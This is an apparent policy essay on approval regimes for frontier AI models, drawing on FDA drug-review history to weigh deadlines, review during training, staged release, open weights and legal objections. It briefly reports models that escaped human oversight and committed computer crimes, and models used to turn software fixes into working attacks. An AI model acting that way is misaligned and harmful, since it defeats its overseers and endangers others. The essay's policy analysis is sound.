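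AI models can also compare a developer's documents with the rules. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino and colleagues (2025) had legal experts assess 120 excerpts from documents about fictional AI systems for compliance with the EU's AI Act. The best language model's ratings agreed closely with the experts'. The excerpts were short and written by another language model, so real files, which may be vague or misleading, are probably harder to assess.

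Suppose a file has to meet 200 requirements and fails ten of them. If the software flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a human reviewer has to read about 19 items instead of 200, but one failure gets through. That trade-off is good for formatting rules but poor if the missed failure concerns biological weapons, so people should still read the most important parts of every file.

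Software of this kind checks whether the documents satisfy the rules, not whether the model behaves as the documents claim. It also needs rules precise enough to check against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation depend on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, automation will save the most on routine records.

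## Deadlines, review during training and staged release

The developer has to wait for a decision no matter who runs the tests. A government can limit the wait with a deadline, start the review before the model is finished, or let some customers use the model while the review continues. All of these can save time without removing a test, but they affect how much the regulator knows when the public gets the model.

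### What happens when time runs out

A review clock sets a deadline for the regulator's decision and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Under that rule, either the model counts as approved and the developer may release it, or the developer must keep waiting.

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes how Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve the drug because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. She could keep refusing because the company had to resubmit an incomplete application, which restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

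The delay was Americans' main protection from thalidomide. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept the drug off the market. The usual animal tests and a trial of normal size might have missed the danger. The decisive evidence came from countries that were already selling the drug.

The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days and required its positive approval, so a drug now stayed off the market if the agency did not respond. Officials faced little penalty for missing the deadline, and it did very little to speed up the FDA. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that the median review before 1992 took 26.6 months, more than four times the limit.

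Developers can also abuse a rule that treats silence as approval, by submitting a huge file just before a holiday and answering questions slowly. Where silence blocks release, a regulator that fears blame can keep asking for more data. The American order on frontier models legally works like the first rule. It gives officials up to 30 days, but Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* notes that it rules out mandatory preclearance, so a developer may release its model when the time is up.

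The better default depends on how much testing the regulator has finished. In the earlier invented example, a model has an expected harm of $400 million and the best review lasts 14 days. If the deadline passes after seven days of testing, seven more days would remove another $100 million of expected harm and cost $70 million in delay, so release should wait. If the model's expected harm were $200 million, the extra days would remove $50 million at the same cost, so release would be better. If testing had not begun by the deadline, waiting seven days would be worthwhile for both models.

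The review clock should therefore run only while the regulator has a complete file and access to the model. To stop officials from pausing it at will, the law could limit the number of pauses and require officials to publish the reason for each one.

### Deadlines paid for by fees

By the late 1980s the FDA was short of money and had a backlog of applications. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. After 1997 it shortened the 12-month deadline to ten. It aims to meet its deadlines for 90% of applications. No law requires it to do so (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*), but missing its goals could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications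 of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

This put pressure on the regulator without letting untested drugs through by default. The median review time fell to 12.9 months between 1992 and 2012, and to 9.9 months from then until 2022. Reviews also became more predictable. The middle half of review times spanned almost two years before 1992, but only about four months after 2012. A company planning a launch may value predictability nearly as much as the shorter wait.

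Some of the time saved in FDA approvals may have come from weaker evidence requirements rather than from deadlines and fees. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues note that since 1997 the FDA has sometimes accepted one good clinical trial with other confirming evidence, instead of the two trials it used to expect. They conclude that the required quality of evidence has fallen as approvals have become faster.

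Physician's Weekly reports that drug review times fell from over three years to under one between 1983 and 2017, but the total time drugs took to reach patients after human testing was authorised did not change. A review deadline limits only the regulator's part of the work, so it may save developers no time if they respond to a short deadline by doing months of extra preparation before they apply.

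Companies also decide when to apply in each country. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* compares five regulators between 2014 and 2022. Their median review times ranged only from 9.2 to 14.1 months, but the median delay before companies applied ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. A smaller country that wants new AI models early may gain more by accepting another country's test files than by shortening its own reviews.

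Fees would suit frontier AI, because developers can afford them and the regulator needs more staff when more models arrive. A fee of $5 million, the assumed cost of a full review, would be 1% of the cost of a $500 million training run. But the regulator could come to depend on the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies paying the fees, which gives them leverage. Congress could avoid giving AI developers this leverage by setting the fee in law and requiring them to pay it whether or not the regulator approves the model.

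### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied how deadlines affected the FDA's decisions, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. This peak did not exist before the deadline. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it.

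They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but this figure is very imprecise, as its standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.5 to 32.

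Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had reported a similar pattern in 2008, and FDA officials disputed it. The pattern may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline. The later study also compared drugs with similar known characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A separate analysis by Downing and colleagues, reported by Healio (2017), found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, and that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others. The second difference is probably due in part to easy cases being reviewed faster. Still, the results suggest that a quick review can be sound and that safety problems come from rushing to finish a slow one.

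In a 2003 survey, FDA staff said that deadlines made it harder to consult outside experts and rushed the final wording of drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA referred fewer drugs to its expert committees once it had deadlines. In an AI review, the corresponding late tasks would be testing the final safeguards and writing the conditions of release, neither of which should be rushed.

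Abolishing formal deadlines would not stop officials from rushing reviews. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more harmful effects, including deaths. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 15% of American approvals come in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Cohen, Gurun and Li estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review, and suggest that officials want to finish pending work.

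A research brief for the Cato Institute proposes spreading drug approvals more evenly or giving some drugs from busy periods another review before the final decision. An AI regulator could do both cheaply. It could finish its tests several days before the deadline and use the remaining time to settle disputes and set conditions. If it still approved a model on the last day, a fresh team could recheck the main findings while only a small group of customers had access.

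Even with these errors, deadlines may have been worthwhile. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at about 56,000 years, which they call an extreme upper bound because they attribute every withdrawal to the fee laws.

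That bound is less reliable than it sounds because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, which miss many cases. It includes only 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, while the low end of the FDA epidemiologist's estimate, described earlier, is 27,000. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues assume, Vioxx alone would account for more than 430,000 lost years of life, which exceeds their highest estimate of the benefit. Nobody has shown that a slower review would have stopped Vioxx, so this doesn't prove that the deadlines did net harm. But the harm from one wrongly approved product can outweigh the benefit of years of faster approvals if enough people use it, and a popular AI model can gain users much faster than a drug.

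### Starting the review during training

Training a frontier model takes months, and much of a review doesn't need the finished model. During training, officials can inspect the developer's security, agree on which dangers to test for, and build the tests. If the review includes a trial with novices, they can also recruit the participants and measure how well they do without the model's help.

Starting the review during training can save a lot of money. Suppose a deep review takes 37 days and the developer's own final tests take 25. If both start when the model is finished, the review delays release by 12 days. If officials do 22 days of their work during training, without dropping any tests, the remaining 15 days fit within the developer's own testing. The review then adds no delay, and the developer saves $120 million at the hypothetical cost of $10 million a day.

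Similarly, the FDA can review parts of an application for a "fast track" drug before the company submits the rest, and it gives makers of "breakthrough" drugs intensive advice during development. By the end of 2022, it had approved 221 new drugs with the fast track designation and 116 with the breakthrough designation.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run and perhaps later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Independent evaluators would test the model throughout training. At the end, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing release. The process in *Certified Safe* also settles the requirements for release while the model is still training, so the developer does not learn of a new requirement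 in the final week.

Early notice needs to describe a model's expected abilities, planned tools and likely form of release, and developers need to update it when any of these change. If officials learn only that a large training run has begun, they can reserve staff but can't prepare tests for a new kind of model. Some of their preparation will be wasted because developers abandon some models. This matters for a regulator short of testers, but the loss is usually small compared with the harm of delaying a finished frontier model.

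The main risk of review during training is that the released model differs from the version officials tested. After the main training run, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason for longer. A version saved halfway through may not yet use tools properly, so it may fail a hacking test that the finished model could pass easily. Abilities can also jump late in training, and a developer that fixes one fault may create another.

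The FDA has collected 22 cases in which mid-stage drug trials were misleading about a drug's safety or effectiveness. It chose those cases because the results diverged, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that promising early evidence can be wrong even when the drug stays the same between stages, whereas an AI model usually changes.

Early tests are therefore better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a half-trained model can help a novice make a nerve agent, officials should expect the finished model to do so too, unless the developer has removed the ability. If the half-trained model can't help, the finished model still needs to be tested. Officials can save time on the final test by reusing the questions, equipment and human baseline from the earlier one.

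The review also needs a cut-off for changes, so the developer could freeze the model when final testing starts. After that, correcting a spelling mistake in the user interface would require no new tests, but adding a tool or training the model further would require officials to repeat every test whose result might change.

### Staged release as provisional approval

Under staged release, a limited group gets the model first, and the public gets it once the regulator and developer know more. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 two months later, at the government's request.

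In an approval system, the first stage would be a provisional approval with written limits. The table gives a sample scheme with invented numbers.

| Stage | Who has access | What reviewers watch | What allows wider release | What stops or narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, 7 days | 20 vetted organisations and hired attackers | Ways round the safeguards and unexpected abilities | The developer has fixed every serious fault | A fault that gives substantial help with mass harm |
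| Limited sale, 21 days | 5,000 customers with verified identities | Misuse, false alarms and behaviour with real tools | Misuse stays below an agreed rate | A serious incident or a rise in misuse that new filters don't stop |
| General sale | Anyone | Incident reports and random deep checks | Not applicable | A finding that would have blocked approval |

Real use can expose faults that are too rare for tests to find. If each of the 5,000 customers has 20 conversations a day, the limited sale produces 2.1 million conversations in 21 days. A fault that occurs once in 700,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but someone would still have to notice it.

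However, vetted customers' use of the model reveals little about deliberate misuse, because people who want to build weapons are unlikely to apply under their own names. Three weeks without problems at banks and hospitals is weak evidence of what a criminal could do. The preview therefore also needs people hired to attack the model, and reviewers should give these attackers' results more weight than a low number of complaints.

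Staged release reduces the cost of longer testing because some customers benefit while testing continues. In the basic example, a 14-day review leaves $100 million of expected harm. Suppose a preview provides half the economic benefit of a full release, so each extra day of testing costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Seven more days would cost $35 million and halve the remaining expected harm to $50 million. The net gain would be $15 million, minus any harm caused by preview customers.

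A preview could also be the default when the review deadline passes without a decision. The developer would get some income and the regulator would keep some control, so neither would gain as much by stalling. This default makes sense only after officials have checked for the gravest dangers, because even 20 organisations should not receive a model that nobody has examined.

The government must also say how it chooses the early customers. An unpublished list could favour large companies or friends of officials, and firms left out may lose business to rivals that have the better model. Published criteria, such as a security standard and a legitimate need, would reduce the risk of favouritism and let a small hospital or foreign software company apply.

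### Overdue follow-up trials

Accelerated drug approval, which began in 1992, shows how provisional approval can become permanent in practice. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For example, it may show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours without yet showing that patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA had approved 133 new drugs this way by the end of 2022, about 11% of those approved since the programme began.

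Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues report significant delays in the follow-up trials. The company has little reason to hurry, because it is already selling the drug and a bad result could end sales. Officials also lose power once patients and doctors rely on a product. The AI Now Institute describes a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act after a drug reaches the market. In the Downing analysis, drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety problems, though the programme also attracts drugs that are for very sick patients and are less well understood.

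By 2022 Congress, government watchdogs and some of the FDA's own leaders were scrutinising the accelerated approval programme. Perrone (2022), in *The FDA’s speedy approval of experimental new drugs*, reported that the FDA had granted ten accelerated approvals with less than a month of the year left, fewer than in any of the previous five years. Later that December, Congress let the FDA require companies to have a follow-up trial under way before approval.

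Staged release gives an AI developer a stronger reason to deliver missing evidence than accelerated approval gives a company. Accelerated approval usually opens the whole market for the approved use at once, so the company gets most of what it wanted before it delivers that evidence. An AI developer in a preview, by contrast, still wants to sell to the general public. The regulator loses this advantage if it lets the early stages grow so large that general release adds little revenue.

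A provisional approval should also expire on a fixed date unless the developer has supplied the evidence. Access would then return to the previous stage without officials having to prove that the model is dangerous. The date has to be early enough that withdrawing access is still practical. Moving 5,000 customers back to an older model would be inconvenient, but cutting off 50 million people who have used the new one for a year would be politically very difficult.

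The terms should define a serious incident in advance, because the lack of an agreed standard made the Fable withdrawal so costly. They should also allow smaller steps than full withdrawal, so that if only one tool is dangerous, the developer can switch it off and keep the rest of the model available.

### Why open weights cannot be staged after publication

All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model, and the developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. After that, the release cannot be reversed, even if new evidence emerges.

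A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still stage access first by running the model on its own computers. This preview can reveal unexpected abilities, but it is a weaker test of the risks of open weights because customers can't freely retrain the model. Reviewers should therefore test fine-tuned copies before the developer publishes the weights.

Giving a limited group the model's weights is much riskier than giving it online access. If 50 organisations receive copies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them during the preview, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will leak them and make the model public. A preview that shares weights therefore needs nearly the same safety evidence as full publication.

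## Two objections: that any approval gate costs too much, and that a lighter one protects too little

People can already download powerful AI models from abroad, whatever an American regulator decides. Some critics conclude that even an efficient approval gate burdens American companies without keeping dangerous abilities from anyone, so making it cheaper is pointless. Other critics think a gate protects the public because it is demanding, so making it quicker and cheaper will probably weaken that protection.

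### The case against any gate

Shortly before the June 2026 order, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Two replies set out the case against this. One came from Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The other was a newsletter article, Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Together they rest on four premises:

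- Models last only months, so any wait uses up a large share of their useful life.
- Delay withholds benefits from everyone who would have used the model, including people who defend computer networks.
- Foreign and open-weight models escape the gate, so determined criminals get similar abilities anyway.
- Officials who can hold up a model will sooner or later do so for political reasons.

If all four hold, streamlining is not enough to justify the approval gate, because it would shorten the wait but not change the foreign models or the politics.

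Both authors support voluntary testing. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to test models by agreement with developers, and Out of Control also supports quick responses to concrete threats. The Cato Institute shares their fear of political interference and calls FDA-style approval undesirable for AI. Its objection is less absolute, though, because it also asks Congress for a regime set out in statute and limited to significant risks.

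### How much of a model's life a review takes up

Out of Control puts a model's life at 10 to 15 months and contrasts this with the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration. Castro cites safety reviews of new aircraft that last five to nine years. The drug figure overstates the wait for approval because it includes discovery and years of trials. The FDA's own review takes about ten months.

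A ten-month review would still take up most of a model's life, so the premise does rule out copying the FDA's process. It is a much weaker argument against a short review. A full 30-day wait is 7% to 10% of a life of 10 to 15 months, and the five-day delay in the earlier example is less than 2%.

Even these percentages are slightly misleading. If review delays every model by 30 days, each model's successor also arrives 30 days late, so each stays on sale as long as before. The delay instead keeps customers a month behind where they would have been. This harm is greater when AI improves faster, and a developer whose rivals face no review also loses sales. Both harms depend on the length of the added delay, which the regulator can control.

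### Who goes without the new model

The newsletter Out of Control uses propranolol, a beta-blocker, as its main example of harmful delay. The FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested outside the agency's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments. The newsletter predicts that approval delays would do more harm in AI, because a general-purpose model can help with many tasks at once, including medicine and fraud detection.

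However, the AIDS patients had no good alternative, while most people waiting for a new model still have the old one. The difference between the old and new models may be small for a hospital that wants help reading scans, but large for a security team facing attackers with better tools.

Software companies sometimes publish the code for a security fix before they send the update to users, and a recent experiment shows how quickly attackers could use that code. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have good reason to want the strongest models early.

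An approval gate that keeps everyone waiting hurts defenders, but if they get to preview the model first, they have a head start over attackers. *Out of Control* itself calls such early access reasonable.

### Open models and the value of a veto

The best open models are now months behind the leading closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag as of 3 December 2026 by finding how long ago the leading closed models had reached the best open models' scores. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

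The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers slightly older models and reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in the Firefox experiment, was a few months behind the best closed models on hacking and biology. It refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant. Mozilla reports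 that Washington considered banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

The lag limits how much harm a veto can prevent. The model in the earlier examples has $400 million of expected harm, which we assume would build up evenly over a year on sale. If an equally dangerous open model appears after 93 days, blocking the closed one prevents only the first 93 days of harm, or about $102 million. With the earlier invented figures for testing speed and the cost of delay, the best review length then falls from 14 days to less than one.

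| Expected harm over a year (invented) | Best review if no open equivalent appears | If one appears after 200 days | If one appears after 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 14 days | 8 days | Less than 1 day |
| $4 billion | 37 days | 31 days | 23 days |

So the escape argument is strong against reviewing moderately risky models but much weaker against reviewing the most dangerous ones. The table probably understates the value of waiting, because it assumes nobody uses the time to prepare. If software companies repair their products during those 93 days, the open model will do less damage when it is released. Harm may also come early in the year instead of being spread evenly across it, since a group that wants to start an epidemic has no need to wait.

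Castro compares the problem to encryption, where limits on mainstream American products would not stop criminals from finding strong encryption elsewhere. But a few programmers can write an encryption program, while very few organisations can train a frontier model. Restricting a frontier model would therefore delay access to an equivalent for some time, even though restricting encryption would not.

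Review also shortens the lead of American developers. A 30-day delay that foreign rivals avoid would cut a 93-day lead by almost a third, while a five-day delay would cut it by only 5%. The loss may be smaller if open developers train their models on the output of closed ones, because a later American release would then delay them too. Of the four premises, this one depends least on how well officials design the gate, because they can shorten the delay but can't control how far behind rivals are.

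### Political use of the gate

Castro thinks a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's new models. If the government had that power, developers would compete on their relations with officials as well as on their technology. Cato adds that retaliation is especially likely against a product people use to express opinions.

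The fear is reasonable, but the danger would remain without a gate. The government used export controls, which were designed for another purpose, to withdraw Claude Fable. Cato also mentions the power to label a company a supply chain risk, and Castro notes that officials could impose conditions through government contracts. The government would keep all of these powers even if Congress rejected every approval bill.

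An approval gate would give officials another way to put pressure on companies, and one that is easy to use unnoticed. An official who dislikes a company could hold up its model by answering slowly, without ever refusing it. A binding deadline and a limit on pauses make this harder. They can't take politics out of the decision entirely, because somebody has to judge how much danger is acceptable, but a law can settle who makes that judgment and how openly.

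*Out of Control* also warns that paperwork favours large companies. *Certified Safe* considers this fairly easy to fix, since few small firms would be covered and the government could subsidise those that were. That reasoning holds while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but it weakens if officials leave a compute threshold unchanged as the cost of crossing it falls.

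Castro would prefer the law to treat AI as it treats speech, where people can publish first and face penalties for fraud or defamation afterwards. *Certified Safe* gives two reasons why this would not be enough for frontier AI. Few people understand how the models work, so a victim would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Penalties after the event also suit harms that a company can pay for, but the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything it owns.

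### The case against a lighter gate

The opposite objection is that a lighter approval gate protects too little. *Certified Safe* describes the extra testing that developers do to satisfy a regulator as the major benefit of approval, but that testing also takes time and money. The paper therefore doubts that overhead can fall to a level the industry would accept without making the regulator's decisions less reliable.

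The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has the most power just before release, because the company needs the regulator's consent to start selling. Large technology companies can treat later fines as a routine expense. Officials therefore have a strong reason to get everything they need before they approve the release.

The strength of the evidence required is separate from the time it takes to collect. Doing part of the review during training saves days without lowering the standard of evidence, but accepting the developer's word lowers it. *Certified Safe* expects reviews to speed up as officials build a stock of reusable tests, and cites the FDA's faster reviews as an example. However, some of the FDA's gain in speed may reflect weaker evidence, so the example also supports the objection that a lighter gate protects too little.

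Political pressure may also lead regulators to cut back the review too much. A developer can count the days it loses to review, but nobody knows which dangers a shorter review missed until one of them does harm. AI Now says that companies can outspend consumer groups on lobbying and that officials may hope for jobs in the industry. Scott Gottlieb, for instance, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA.

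Out of Control predicts the reverse, since officials are blamed mostly for wrongful approvals. Both accounts can be right at different times. Most of the complaints come from companies until the first disaster, after which the public remembers the victims and officials become cautious. Frontier AI has had alarming incidents but no disaster comparable to the mass poisoning that led to American drug approval, so for now the pressure probably favours speed. The cut in the government's own review while officials were drafting the June order fits this pattern.

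The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September reflects this worry. It cites models that escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes during the summer. At a minimum, the signatories want binding government standards, independent audits, and evaluation before internal as well as public use, and they want states to keep the right to go further. But they do not ask for a veto over each release or rule out a fast review, so a regulator could meet their demands and still remove duplicate tests and idle days.

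Supporters of a heavy gate also stress that some harms cannot be undone. This justifies long reviews for models that could cause such harms, but not for a modest update.

The hardest point to answer is that the tests are too unreliable to shorten. *Certified Safe* compares them with American rules for commercial space launches, which limit the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast to 0.0001. Nobody can calculate such a number for a frontier model. Aviation rules also draw on long experience of what goes wrong. For example, airliners must have an emergency way for cabin crew to enter the cockpit in case the pilots collapse. Reviewers of AI can't be sure that their list of dangers is complete, or that safeguards which work individually will also work in combination.

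A longer review helps when a test catches a danger only some of the time, but a danger that the test can never detect calls for a different test. If the tests are useless, a long review adds expense and delay without adding protection, which also weakens the case for a heavy gate. AI Now doubts that FDA-style approval suits general-purpose models, since nobody can list all their uses in advance, and suggests that bank regulation may be a better guide.

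### Published standards, written reasons and appeals

Better procedures could answer part of each objection. A regulator could publish its standards, give written reasons for each decision and allow a quick appeal, all of which Cato says the current American process lacks. These changes would make political favouritism easier to expose and save developers some of the time they spend guessing at the standards, but they would do nothing about open models.

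Appeals could even weaken protection, because only developers are likely to use them. A developer can go to court the day after officials refuse its model, but the people a wrongly approved model would harm don't yet know who they are. Officials who dislike being sued will then find it safer to approve models.

The regulator should therefore have to justify approvals as well as refusals. AI Now notes that a 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. An AI regulator could publish how often its tests catch planted dangers and what the developer changed during the review. It could withhold details that would help an attacker until the developer had fixed the fault.

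An appeal also has to be fast, since the model could be obsolete before an ordinary lawsuit ended. One option is an independent panel that must rule within ten days, after which the parties could still go to court. Its members would need clearance to see classified tests. The public reasons could then state the danger and the strength of the evidence without revealing the test prompts.

### Free speech

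Castro and Out of Control both compare releasing a model to publishing. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it is published. To stop a newspaper from printing a secret, for instance, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

A licensing system faces a less demanding test, according to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. It can survive if it includes four safeguards, and the current American review would do badly on most of them if it became compulsory without other changes:

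- **Clear standards.** Officials choose models with a classified benchmark, and their framework was still unpublished in October.
- **A prompt decision.** The 30-day limit would help, but a rule that let silence block a release indefinitely would be risky.
- **Access to a court.** An informal request leaves a judge with little to examine.
- **A burden on the government to justify a refusal.** This conflicts with the demand that developers prove their models safe.

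The conflict over the burden of proof is serious, because supporters of strict approval value it for making the company prove its case. A law could divide the burden. The developer could not release the model until it had run the required tests and handed over the results. If officials then refused approval, they would have to show why the results justified the refusal. This is weaker than drug law, but it still gives the government the evidence it needs.

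How strictly a court would judge the system depends partly on what the tests measure. A rule against models that hack computers on their own looks like a limit on conduct, while a rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of what they write. For the second kind of rule, the government would have to show that the rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could do so. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than that of losing control of an AI system, which may seem too abstract.

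Much of this law may not apply, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the output as the user's speech, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Out of Control is therefore right that a gate would invite a constitutional challenge, but wrong to suggest that courts would probably strike the gate down whatever its design.

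### Fair treatment and the power to act

Constitutional law also makes approval harder to take away than to refuse. In *Bell v. Burson*, Georgia had suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents without first considering whether they were at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing before suspension, because drivers have an interest in keeping their licences. A developer with an approved model would have a similar claim to a hearing, stronger than that of a developer still waiting for approval.

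Courts let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, as when a city seizes diseased food. A regulator could therefore switch off a model that posed an immediate danger and hold the hearing soon afterwards. For less urgent cases, Mark and Scher suggest approvals that lapse unless renewed, so that a developer never acquires a permanent right.

A company that officials single out can also sue over unequal treatment. In one case the Supreme Court sided with a homeowner whose village wanted rights over a 33-foot strip of her land before it would connect her water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher think such a claim would rarely defeat an AI regulator if the regulator keeps good records of why it treated companies differently.

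Only Congress can give a compulsory approval gate a secure legal basis. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. CAISI belongs to an institute that sets technical standards but cannot enforce them. A president who made the current review compulsory by order alone would therefore run a high risk of losing in court.

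Even with a good law, the regulator might be too slow to update its rules. A major federal rule can go through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 180 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, so these stages alone can take seven months to a year. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take more than 200 days. By then, many of the models that prompted the change would be obsolete.

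Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI approval from most of these steps. That would keep the tests current, but it would remove the public scrutiny that Cato thinks is missing. Congress could instead write the deadline, the burden of proof and the right of appeal into the law. The agency could then change its list of tests quickly and take public comments afterwards. Judges could still overturn a change if the agency failed to explain it or ignored the evidence.

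### Findings that should change minds

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many benefits it is worth delaying to avoid one disaster, but much of it is about facts that governments could collect.

| Finding | Who should change their mind |
|---|---|
| Reviews regularly uncover serious faults that developers had missed, and add only a few days | Opponents of any gate |
| Open models stay a year or more behind in a dangerous field | Opponents who rely on the escape argument |
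| Open models catch up within weeks in that field, before defenders can prepare | Supporters of a long review for that danger |
| A short review catches as many planted dangers as a long one | Opponents of a lighter gate |
| A short review misses clearly more of them | Supporters of a lighter gate |
| Officials hold up their critics' models longer than similar ones, despite deadlines and appeals | Supporters of any gate |

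Comparing the short and long reviews would take some effort. If the long review catches 90% of planted dangers, the regulator would need to run each review on about 100 test models to have a good chance of noticing that the short one catches only 75%. Many of the test models could be cheap variations on older models, and reviewers should not know which test models are dangerous.

There may already be evidence on whether a review finds faults that developers miss. OpenAI and the government both know what changed in GPT-5.6 during their talks. If they published a summary, readers could see whether the review found any danger that OpenAI had missed.
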